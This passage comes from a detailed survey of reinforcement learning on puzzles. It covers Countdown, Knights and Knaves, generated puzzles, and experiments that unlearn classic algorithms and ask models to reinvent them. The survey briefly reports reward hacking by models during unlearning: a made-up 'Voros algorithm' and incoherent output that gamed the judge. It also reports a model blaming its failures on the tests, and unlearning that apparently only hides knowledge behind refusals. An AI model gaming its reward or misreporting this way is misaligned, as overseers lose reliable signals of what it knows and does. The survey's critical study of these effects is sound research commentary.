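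Park and colleagues saw something similar. Their Llama models usually guessed one expression and padded the answer with repetition or gibberish. After a short round of supervised training, Llama-3.2-3B learned the patterns in the same order as Qwen. Park and colleagues describe this training as teaching the format, but its examples also contained several failed attempts, each marked as incorrect, before the solution. The examples therefore showed the model the habit that Gandhi and colleagues consider essential.

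Earlier training can also determine the order in which a model searches. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained 17-million-parameter models from scratch on puzzles with four numbers. One model learned from complete depth-first searches, including dead ends, and the other only from correct solutions. The first model largely copied the order of the searches and made more mistakes on the puzzles where depth-first search made more. The second needed no more than ten separate attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve, but it relied on an outside checker to pick out the correct attempt.

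After GRPO, the model that could backtrack improved at every computing budget, and Qin and colleagues report that it found new search strategies. The model trained only on solutions improved when given a single attempt but got worse when given many. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks.

### How a trained model recognises a solution

Lee and colleagues studied a Qwen2.5-3B model after reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model had come to follow every attempt with either "(this works)" or, if the target was 28, "(not 28)". This uniform format let them examine its internal activity just before each verdict.

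A simple classifier trained on that activity told correct attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy at most layers. To find where the signal came from, Lee and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. They found that 33 of the 576 heads focused on the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct result. Switching off all 33, or just three of them, made the model reject correct solutions and keep searching in nearly all of 300 test cases. As a baseline, they switched off randomly chosen heads.

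The starting model had similar machinery. Given five worked examples, it could solve puzzles in the same style, and switching off the 33 heads disrupted its checking too. Switching off the three heads had less effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer places. They do not claim to have found the whole mechanism, and switching off other small sets of heads could also disable checking. The result covers only problems that state the target in advance, where checking means comparing two numbers.

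Recognising a solution is different from finding one. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on written Countdown searches, without reinforcement learning. A simple classifier could predict from the model's activity whether it would end with a correct answer. Its predictions were better than chance early in the search and reached 0.94 by the end, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But pushing the activity in the direction associated with success did not reliably help the model solve puzzles. Lee and colleagues used a similar method to change their model's verdict, sometimes making it announce a solution it had not found.

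### How far to trust the written search

The text of a Countdown answer shows which expressions the model wrote down, and a program can check every value and verdict. The experiments by Lee and colleagues also show that "(this works)" depended on the model actually comparing a value with the target. Such a remark would be harder to trust in a task where nobody has traced the check to the model's internal activity.

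The text shows less about what the model computed without writing it down. Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen at first explained its checks, with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later just listed attempts until one worked. Counting the explanations would suggest that it had stopped checking. Qin and colleagues trained another model on searches with one intermediate step left out. It did about as well as their model trained only on solutions, so it could evidently do a step of the search internally. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), models that reason without writing any text settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of multiple-choice questions.

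Written reasoning can also be nearly empty. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a Countdown model that wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406 and stopped, though the left side equals 504. When the researchers forced such a model to explain its answer, its reasoning contradicted that answer.

What a model writes about its strategy reveals little about how it chooses its next attempt. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025), the planning phrases of a GRPO-trained Countdown model were mostly "different approach" and "different combination", which a model could write whether its search was clever or blind. The attempts are more informative. An experimenter can compare their order with known search methods, as Qin and colleagues did, and test whether the model tries promising expressions earlier than a random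 guesser would.

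## Knights and Knaves, logic grids and other familiar puzzles

Researchers write programs to generate many well-known puzzles as training data, including Countdown, Sudoku, Knights and Knaves, and logic grids, in which the solver works out from clues which person owns which house or pet. Books and websites explain the rules of these puzzles and how to solve them, so a model has probably read about them in pretraining. A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence of a new skill. These puzzles have drawn attention mainly because models trained on them sometimes get better at mathematics too.

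### Two islanders and four possibilities

In Knights and Knaves, everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two islanders. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. A solver can check all four ways of assigning the two roles.

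| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | False | No, both knights would be lying |
| Knight | Knave | True | True | No, Oliver would be a truthful knave |
| Knave | Knight | False | True | Yes |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No, Zoey would be a truthful knave |

It is quicker to start with Oliver. If he is a knight, his statement is true and Zoey is a knave. If he is a knave, his statement is false, which again makes Zoey a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Oliver is a knight.

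Each extra person doubles the number of possibilities, so a puzzle with eight people has 256. A program can generate the statements, test every possibility and keep only puzzles with exactly one solution.

### Programs that write puzzles

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes the library used for the puzzle scores in the opening section. The library contains more than 100 generators, each with a checker, for subjects including algebra, graphs, logic and games. Some settings change the difficulty, and others change only the wording or variable names.

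People wrote those generators one by one. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write generators instead. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords, such as "stable matching", and asked it eight times per keyword for a Python program that generates puzzles, words them as questions and checks the answers. The same model then reviewed the programs. They discarded any program whose puzzles did not become significantly harder to solve as its difficulty setting rose, which left 418.

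One of these programs asks for the cheapest path from the top left of a grid to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

A solver who always steps to the neighbour with the lower number gets a total of 2 + 5 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 7 + 2 = 25. Going down the left edge and along the bottom gives 24, the minimum. The checker finds the minimum by computing the lowest total for reaching each cell in turn, so the language model that wrote the checker never has to solve a grid itself.

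He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 of the puzzles. Its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 23 reasoning tasks, rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. When they instead rewarded agreement with answers that Claude had worked out in prose, accuracy reached only 68.8%. With the total number of puzzles held constant, accuracy was highest with the most programs, at 75.2% with 400, 69.9% with 100 and 71.2% with 25. The better result with 25 programs than with 100 suggests that the choice of programs matters as well as their number.

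A language model produced some of the keywords after being shown one problem from each BIG-Bench Hard task, so the training puzzles covered similar topics to the test. These gains are therefore not a clean test of transfer. On a harder successor benchmark, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, compared with 13.1% for always giving the most common answer to each task.

### Logic-RL

Xie and colleagues describe their Knights and Knaves puzzles as unseen data for the starting model, but only the individual puzzles are unseen, not the type of puzzle. If the model scores higher after training, it may have learned a procedure for these puzzles, become more careful in general, or learned how to present an answer.

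They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. They used REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, does not need PPO's second network. A correct answer in the required format earned 3 points, a wrong one in that format lost half a point, and an unreadable one could lose 3. They kept tightening the format rules because early versions of the model skipped the reasoning or guessed repeatedly.

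The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The trained model had not practised on puzzles with two or eight people.

| People | Random guess | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 49 | 99 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 40 | 99 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 25 | 94 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 11 | 92 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 6 | 91 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 2 | 80 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1 | 67 |

The improvement on eight-person puzzles is large, but the starting model could already solve some of the smaller puzzles, so training had many correct solutions to reinforce from the start. The paper does not report pass@k curves, so it cannot show whether training led the model to solutions it could not produce before or made it more likely to produce ones it already could.

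During training, the model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. Words such as "verify" gradually became more common, and the model was already checking its work and exploring alternatives by step 10. Xie and colleagues conclude that there was probably no sudden "aha moment". Ten steps is very little training, so I think the simplest explanation is that the model already did both before training.

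To test for memorization, they altered puzzles from the training set. In one alteration, Zoey says instead that Oliver is a knight or she is. Oliver's statement still makes her a knave, so her new statement must be false and Oliver is a knave too. A model that had memorized the old answer would get this wrong. Their memorization score is

accuracy on the training puzzles × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change)

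A model that solves 90% of the training puzzles, and still solves 80% of those after they are altered, scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Rejection fine-tuning raised this score quickly but test accuracy only slightly, whereas reinforcement learning raised test accuracy much more, with little or no increase in the score. However, the rejection fine-tuning data included only the shortest correct answers, which may have discouraged the long reasoning that the model trained with reinforcement learning developed. The alterations also leave the rules of the game unchanged, so they test whether the model has memorized particular puzzles, not whether it works from the rules it is given.

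The most cited result is that, after reinforcement learning that included no mathematics, the model's scores rose by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on AMC problems from 2022 and 2023. These gains are relative. If the model began near 9.8%, the score He and colleagues measured for a sister model on AIME 2024, a 125% gain is about 12 percentage points. The benchmarks are also old enough for memorization to affect scores, as the fragment tests on Qwen models showed.

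### Later tests of transfer to mathematics

Later experiments found smaller and less consistent gains. He and colleagues raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 9.8% to 14.0%. SynLogic, a similar system with 35 hand-written tasks, reported 10.0%.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 percentage points and Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained half a point, less than the standard error. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models also gained far more than Llama from random rewards, so a large gain in Qwen alone is weak evidence that the model learned mathematics from the puzzles.

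The MATH test included no worked examples and the GSM8K test included eight, which may be another reason for the difference. On BIG-Bench Hard, the ReSyn model's lead over the model it was trained from fell from 9.3 points with no examples to 4.8 with one and 2.8 with three. Examples show a model how to set out its reasoning, so they apparently supplied some of what training had taught.

Transfer between Reasoning Gym categories supports the same conclusion. Training on games raised algebra accuracy from 23.8% to 45.6%, but the model's reward on the games levelled off early, so it probably did not carry much skill at games over to algebra. Training on algorithmic tasks raised geometry accuracy from 0.8% to 23.2%. Because accuracy started near zero, part of that gain could come from the model learning to put its answer where the checker reads it.

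Stojanovski and colleagues also report that training on some games raised accuracy on a held-out game from 0.0% to 3.3%, and they suggest this shows entirely new reasoning abilities. With three runs of 50 problems, 3.3% is about five correct answers in 150, which is too few to support the claim.

In *From Zero to Sudoku Hero*, Tekin, Garg and Venkatesh (2025) of the chip maker Cerebras trained the purely pretrained Qwen3-8B-Base on 4×4 Sudoku grids. Its average accuracy rose from 14% to 97% on those grids and from 3.3% to 23% on ordinary 9×9 grids, which it had not trained on. Its scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 also improved. When they trained the post-trained Qwen3-8B on 9×9 Sudoku, its AIME scores fell slightly. Post-training had already taught that model to reason at length, so it had less to gain from Sudoku.

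### Training on puzzles only

Most of Logic-RL's successors also measured only single-attempt accuracy, which leaves the same question open. The Enigmata system was also trained on mathematics, and ProRL's prolonged run combined puzzles with other tasks, so their gains cannot be attributed to the puzzles.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tried to avoid both problems. They post-trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on puzzles alone and measured pass@32 on difficult mathematics. They used four puzzles from Simon Tatham's free collection:

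- Bridges: link islands so that each has the stated number of bridges.
- Pattern: shade cells to match the lengths of the runs given for each row and column.
- Undead: place monsters among mirrors so that the stated number is visible from each edge.
- Galaxies: divide a grid into symmetrical regions.

The starting model solved none of the 200 test puzzles of each type in one attempt. Maniparambil and colleagues expected it to earn too few rewards for reinforcement learning, so they first trained it on correct solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner. They then used reinforcement learning with GSPO, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but limits the change in the probability of a whole answer instead of each token. The reward included partial credit proportional to the cube of the share of correct cells, so a board that was 80% right earned about half of the maximum partial credit and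 one that was 50% right earned an eighth.

Accuracy on Bridges rose from 0% to 28.0% after the supervised stage and to 79.5% after reinforcement learning. Final accuracy on the other three puzzles was between 53.5% and 65.0%. The model also improved on grids one size larger than those it had practised on. In the answers the group analysed, correct solutions to 8×8 Bridges rose from 185 before reinforcement learning to 1,181 after, though larger instances have the same ambiguities here as in Countdown.

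On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, pass@32 rose from 16% to 23% after the supervised stage and to 29% after reinforcement learning. Maniparambil and colleagues interpret this as an exception to the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, because the trained model solved more problems than the original even when both had many attempts.

Much of the gain on mathematics came from the supervised stage, which raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 from 34.0% to 73.1%. Reinforcement learning added only 2.3 points. In the supervised stage the model learned from DeepSeek's written reasoning, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek was solving puzzles, but it reasoned in the style of a model trained extensively on mathematics.

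### Moves that reinforcement learning suppressed

To see what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues split each answer into passages of roughly 80 to 250 tokens and sorted them into nine kinds: planning, setting up notation, listing cases, proposing a hypothesis, computing, checking, backtracking, summarising, and everything else. Two language models labelled 35,000 passages, and a small classifier trained to reproduce their labels scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

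The table gives averages per answer on OlymMATH-Hard. The longest run is the number of consecutive passages spent on computing, checking or setting up.

| Model | Hypotheses | Backtracks | Longest run | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 1.5% | 16% |
| After supervised training | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 2.7% | 23% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 2.8% | 29% |
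| Or reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 3.2% | 36% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the length of the runs. On the training puzzles, it also cut hypotheses and backtracks by 95–98% within 20 steps, while accuracy rose. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model usually picks the right approach to a puzzle, a detour seldom changes the result, and training discourages it. On a hard mathematics problem, the first approach often fails, and the model is then unable to backtrack and try another.

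Their remedy rewards correct answers that are unusual. A frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised training estimates how improbable each token of an answer is. The answer's novelty score is the average improbability, on a logarithmic scale, of its 100 least likely tokens. An average over all 25,000 tokens would hardly vary between answers, because most tokens are predictable. The method then standardizes the scores across the correct answers to each puzzle, limits the results to between −2 and 2, and multiplies them by 0.1 to get the bonuses. If three correct answers have scores of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.7, their bonuses are about −0.10, −0.03 and +0.14. Wrong answers get no bonus.

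The bonus raised pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard from 29% to 36%, and backtracking returned to its earlier level. The difference in pass@32 depends on few problems. The bonus model solved 16 that the ordinary model missed and missed 9 that the ordinary model solved. If each of these 25 problems were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. The bonus model's 512 attempts at the 16 problems produced only 24 correct answers. A model with that success rate would fail all 32 attempts at a problem about one time in five, so another round of sampling could change which problems count as solved.

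The link to backtracking is also weak. Sequences that combine a hypothesis with a backtrack appeared in 3 of those 24 correct answers and 8 of the 488 wrong ones. The rate was about eight times as high among correct answers, but 21 of them had no such sequence.

### General habits or puzzle procedures

The gain on mathematics suggests that training strengthened general habits such as checking, since a procedure for solving Bridges puzzles can't solve an algebra problem. The strongest support is that the model with the bonus was the best at mathematics but solved only 46.0% of Bridges puzzles, compared with 79.5% for the model without it. If skill at the puzzles had carried over, the model without the bonus should have done better at mathematics.

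Maniparambil and colleagues also compared the model's solutions before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, on problems it solved both times. After training, it usually took the same approach but carried it further, with additional checks. Gandhi and colleagues found the same kind of change in Countdown, where training made existing habits more frequent.

However, the model also seems to have learned something specific to the puzzles. It almost stopped backtracking on them while its accuracy rose, as one would expect if it had found a direct procedure. Tekin and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in Sudoku. With further training on 9×9 grids, their model improved on the easier grids but settled on a single strategy that did not solve the hardest. "General habits" is also too broad a description of what helped in mathematics, because ordinary reinforcement learning improved pass@32 while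 suppressing backtracking. In that case, the model carried over persistence in computing and checking.

### Changing the rules

Changing a rule can show whether a model is repeating a memorized procedure or reasoning from the rules in the prompt. Suppose that on Zoey and Oliver's island, knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth. If they make the same two statements, both must be knights. A model that applies the usual rules will still call Zoey a knave.

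Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried such a change with a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, then tested it with them worth 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised training lowered it to 3.4%. The model trained by reinforcement learning evidently used the new values at least some of the time, but the gain was only 3.5 points. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the finding about supervised training, using variations of the same game and of Sokoban.

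Several studies make small edits to famous puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applies. In one example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), the rabbits in Fibonacci's breeding problem are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and used the usual growth sequence, while a model without reasoning training answered correctly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that, more often than not, models still applied the original puzzle's reasoning after such edits.

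These failures show that models can apply a familiar method even when it conflicts with a stated rule, but not how often they do. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructed the people building its puzzles to check that large models still gave the original solution, which selects for failure. The comparisons are also between finished models from 2025, so they cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

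Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, isolated it by training small models from scratch on nine million generated games. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but for some chests the rule has changed and only a hammer works. The key fails 20% of the time even when the rule holds, so one failure is ambiguous. If a fraction ν of chests have changed, the probability that this chest has changed after k failures is

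π = ν ÷ (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν at 5%, π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On a last attempt, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds about 44%. Here that happens after two failures.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching π. After training, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Both changes were towards the more rewarding choice, so training did not simply make the models more persistent.

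The result reversed when the pretraining games rarely included a timely switch to the hammer. When at most one decision in 232 was such a switch, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and training made them use the hammer even less. Of 210 runs at various levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some but not all. Successful runs learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures, and applied it even to a rule on which they had never tried the other tool during training.

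Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed by estimating, before training, how many groups of answers would contain a win with the new tool. About 35 such groups gave a 50% chance of success, and about 80 gave a 90% chance. With four to eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one decision in 232. A model that keeps using a familiar rule after reinforcement learning may therefore have been trained on too few answers in which the new rule succeeded.

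## Algorithms removed from a model and found again

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget the solution to a well-known problem, a process called unlearning, rather than inventing a task absent from its pretraining data. They then gave the model the problem and counted a reinvention if it wrote a program that solved the problem fast enough. Removing the algorithm from the pretraining data and training a new model would have been cleaner, but they judged it prohibitively expensive.

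The experiments covered ten classic algorithms and three open models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with four billion parameters each, and Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, with 14 billion. Each pairing of model and algorithm needed its own round of unlearning.

### Erasing an algorithm

Dijkstra's algorithm, one of the ten, finds the shortest route from a starting point to every other point in a network. It repeatedly picks the unvisited point with the shortest known distance from the start, then checks whether going through that point shortens the route to any of its neighbours.

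To remove the algorithm, Zhao and colleagues wrote about 80 questions. Some named the algorithm and asked how it worked, and others described the problem and asked for a method. The model sampled four answers to each question, and a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged them. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable, revealed nothing about the algorithm and contained no made-up algorithm names, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then trained the model on these rewards with GRPO.

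The conditions about names and readability block two shortcuts that models took in early trials. One model replaced the removed algorithm with made-up ones such as the "Voros algorithm". Another responded to a request for Dijkstra's algorithm with incoherent text in several languages that mentioned acne medication and tsetse flies.

At first almost every answer earned zero reward because the model explained the algorithm. Rewards that are almost all zero also stop GRPO from learning a hard puzzle, and the remedy was again a supervised warm-up. Zhao and colleagues replaced the algorithm's name in some questions with a random token, collected the model's confused replies, and put the real name back. About 3,000 of these examples trained the model to answer as if the algorithm were unfamiliar.

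During the reinforcement learning, the researchers also forced each answer to begin with a phrase like "I remember it". Otherwise the model might have learned only to open with a refusal, while still being able to write the rest of the answer. At the same time, the model trained on about 20,000 of its own earlier answers to general mathematics and programming questions, to protect its other skills.

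### Checking that it is gone

The check used about 50 new questions per algorithm, some open-ended and some multiple-choice with "I am not sure" among the options. One question listed the steps of Dijkstra's algorithm without its name and asked whether they described a famous algorithm. DeepSeek judged each response five times, based on the model's reasoning as well as its answer. On average, the three models revealed no knowledge in 99.8%, 98.7% and 96.3% of cases. The lowest figure for any single algorithm was 84.0%.

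Removing algorithms also weakened the models' other abilities somewhat. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 81.3% to an average of 77.0%, and Ministral from 85.0% to 75.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe performance as stable, which understates Ministral's ten-point loss. This damage may explain some later failures to reinvent an algorithm.

A more serious problem is that the check measures the same behaviour that training rewarded, so a model that has learned to say "I am not sure" will pass whether or not it still has the knowledge. *RULE* (2025), an earlier method that also uses reinforcement learning for unlearning, openly treats unlearning as learning which questions to refuse. Zhao and colleagues say they aim to erase the knowledge instead, but their reward also depends only on the text of the answer.

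The DeepSeek judge is at least stricter than a word filter. One reward in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) is 1 if an answer contains no expression from a forbidden list and 0 otherwise, so a model could earn it while describing a method in full. DeepSeek gave no reward to an answer that described Dijkstra's procedure without naming it. But it gave full reward to an answer that mentioned a priority queue, a data structure that always returns the smallest item first, even though DeepSeek's own assessment was that this came close to the central idea.

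### Asking for the algorithm back

The main reinvention experiment involves no training. The prompt describes a problem, states how fast the solution must be, and asks the model to derive a new approach. The model can run Python code and submit programs over up to 30 rounds. A program succeeds if it gives the right output on every test within the time and memory limits.

When a submission fails, a verifier explains why. By default the verifier is another copy of the unlearned model, which sees the problem and the failed program and has instructions not to reveal a correct solution. Using the unlearned model avoids reintroducing the algorithm through the feedback.

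Zhao and colleagues gave the model either no hint, a first-level hint with a general idea, or a second-level hint that added a step-by-step description. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the first-level hint is to pick the unvisited point that seems closest to the start and use it to update its neighbours, which is already most of the algorithm. With the second-level hint, the task becomes writing code from a specification. Only the results without a hint are therefore evidence of reinvention in any ordinary sense.

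The table shows how often Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded, as a percentage of 128 attempts spread over eight versions of each problem.

| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray code | Order binary strings so that neighbours differ in one digit | 70.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Euclid | Greatest common divisor of two numbers | 64.8 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| Floyd–Warshall | Shortest routes between all pairs of points | 44.5 | 80.5 | 100.0 |
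| Dijkstra | Shortest routes from one point | 22.7 | 83.6 | 98.4 |
| Bellman–Ford | The same, allowing negative lengths | 15.6 | 64.8 | 92.2 |
| Moore vote | Find an item that fills more than half of a list, using almost no memory | 0.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Prim | Cheapest network that connects all points | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Manacher | Longest palindrome in a text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| KMP | Find a pattern in a text | 0.0 | 10.2 | 18.0 |
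| Strassen | Multiply two matrices | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The strongest model reinvented 50% of the algorithms without a hint, 70% with the first level of hint and 90% with the second. An algorithm counts as reinvented if any of the 128 attempts succeeded. By that count, Ministral did better without hints, reinventing seven of the ten algorithms, although its average success rate was only 3.9%, against 21.8% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reinvented two.

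Zhao and colleagues observe that the easiest targets, Gray code and Euclid's algorithm, have problem statements that leave few possible solutions. KMP, Manacher and Strassen depend on less obvious ideas, and no model found any of them without a hint.

A correct program can also score zero in the table if it is too slow. In a later test, the model's programs for KMP without a hint and for Prim with the first-level hint gave correct outputs on all eight versions of the problem, but they took a little over two seconds on average, which was evidently too long. In these cases the model lacked only the efficient method. The tests also do not check which algorithm a program uses, so a different method that is fast enough would count as a reinvention.

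Removing the verifier cut the average success rate without hints from 21.8% to 9.5%, while using DeepSeek as the verifier raised it to 34.8%. Without a verifier, the model wrote less and tried fewer ideas over successive rounds, and it sometimes attributed its failures to the tests. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse". Feedback mainly made the model much more reliable on algorithms it could already solve. The model solved the same five with and without the original verifier, and DeepSeek's feedback added only Prim, on about two attempts in 128.

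### Strassen's seven multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four numbers in the result. Strassen's method takes seven. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) times the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are:

| Product | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | (1 + 4) × (5 + 8) | 65 |
| M₂ | (3 + 4) × 5 | 35 |
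| M₃ | 1 × (6 − 8) | −2 |
| M₄ | 4 × (7 − 5) | 8 |
| M₅ | (1 + 2) × 8 | 24 |
| M₆ | (3 − 1) × (5 + 6) | 22 |
| M₇ | (2 − 4) × (7 + 8) | −30 |

The top row of the answer is M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ = 19 and M₃ + M₅ = 22. The bottom row is M₂ + M₄ = 43 and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆ = 50.

The extra additions make this method pointless for two-by-two matrices of small numbers. It saves work on larger matrices, where each entry is a block of numbers and every multiplication of blocks uses the same method again. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten rounds reduce the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

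The method is hard to find because most of its parts look useless alone. The first number of the answer should be 1×5 + 2×7, but M₁ also contains 1×8, 4×5 and 4×8, which cancel only when M₄, M₅ and M₇ are added or subtracted. Finding five of the seven products gives nothing faster than the ordinary method, so neither timing nor checking an attempt shows that the search is getting closer. The PREPEND puzzles in Manufactoria posed the same kind of obstacle.

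Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed all 128 attempts at Strassen even with the second-level hint, which gives all seven products, the four sums and pseudocode. Zhao and colleagues then used test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the problem it has to solve. The reward was 1/T for a correct program, where T was its running time, and zero for an incorrect one. Training ran separately on each of the eight versions of the problem, for up to 30 steps with batches of 64. The model found a correct program for five of the eight.

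Following an earlier method, they also added an imaginary answer with the maximum reward to the calculation for any group in which every answer failed. With 64 failures, GRPO's formula then gives each real answer an advantage of −1/√64, or −0.125, instead of zero. This pushes the model away from the answers it just tried, but not toward any particular alternative. It did not help on Moore vote without a hint or on Manacher with the first-level hint, where no program ever earned a reward. On KMP and Prim, training made correct programs faster, but not fast enough.

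The recovery of Strassen is therefore modest evidence of discovery, because the prompt contained the recipe and the model learned to turn it into a working program. The model also generated up to 1,920 programs (30 batches of 64) for each version of the problem during training, compared with 16 before it. Zhao and colleagues do not compare the result with an untrained model that samples as many programs, so extra attempts alone might explain some of the five successes. They suggest that this training amplified signals that appear only when a hint has narrowed the search.

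### Hidden or deleted

Whether the five successes without hints are inventions depends on whether unlearning deletes an algorithm or only stops the model from outputting it. Research on other unlearning methods suggests the second. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several common methods with an attack designed to recover hidden knowledge. The attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method, on facts learned in pretraining and where unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

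Recovery can also happen by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that an unlearned model tends to regain forgotten content when trained on harmless data that does not contain it. A model that had never seen the content should not learn it this way, so some trace of it must survive the unlearning.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains mathematically how this could happen. The last part of a network, which turns internal activity into words, can become insensitive to a piece of knowledge, so that almost none of it reaches the output. The earlier layers determine how much of that knowledge the internal activity still carries. Unlearning that also changes those layers could remove more, so the analysis doesn't establish how much of Dijkstra's algorithm was left in Zhao's models. It does explain why good results on probe questions are not enough to show that the knowledge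 is gone.

One of the published solutions looks like a leak of Dijkstra's algorithm, which the model had supposedly forgotten. The model spent its first three rounds on wrong assumptions and on Bellman–Ford, which is too slow. In the fourth, it wrote that the required speed was possible "if we don't use a heap" and scanned all the unprocessed points instead. A heap is the usual way to build a priority queue, and textbooks distinguish the two standard versions of Dijkstra's algorithm by whether they use a heap or a scan. The printed text is abridged, so the model may have arrived at the heap in a part that was cut, but a heap is an odd thing to rule out while inventing a method from nothing.

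Even perfect unlearning would leave the problem of related knowledge. Prim's algorithm runs almost the same loop as Dijkstra's. Both repeatedly add the closest remaining point, but Prim's measures distance from the network built so far and Dijkstra's from the start. In another attempt, the unlearned model considered taking points in order of distance with a priority queue, then dropped the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm". The reward may have trained it to do this, since the judge counted any suggestion that Prim's algorithm could find shortest paths as a leak.

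*Unlearning as Ablation* proposes testing scientific discovery in the same way, by removing a result along with its supporting lemmas, its paraphrases and anything that implies it. For Dijkstra's algorithm, this might include Prim's algorithm, heaps and the updating step shared with Bellman–Ford. Removing all of that would make a fairer test of invention from scratch, but the model might no longer be able to write any program about networks. Some leftover knowledge is acceptable, since human inventors also work from neighbouring ideas, but nobody has specified how much.

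Zhao and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by distilling the unlearned model into a new one, which should not pick up knowledge that never appears in the unlearned model's outputs. Without a hint, the new model could solve the same five algorithms but not the other five. The average success rate was practically unchanged at about 21%, though individual rates changed considerably. Gray code fell from 70.3% to 39.1%, while Euclid's algorithm rose from 64.8% to 81.2%.

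This is the best evidence in their favour, but its strength depends on the distillation. If the new model begins with most of the old one's parameters, it can retain hidden knowledge without learning it from any output. The published settings appear to be mild. Zhao and colleagues say that unlearning after the fact does not certify that knowledge has been erased, and that they cannot rule out an influence from leftover knowledge. These caveats are in tension with their suggestion that the models have "a genuine capacity for algorithmic invention beyond memorized retrieval".

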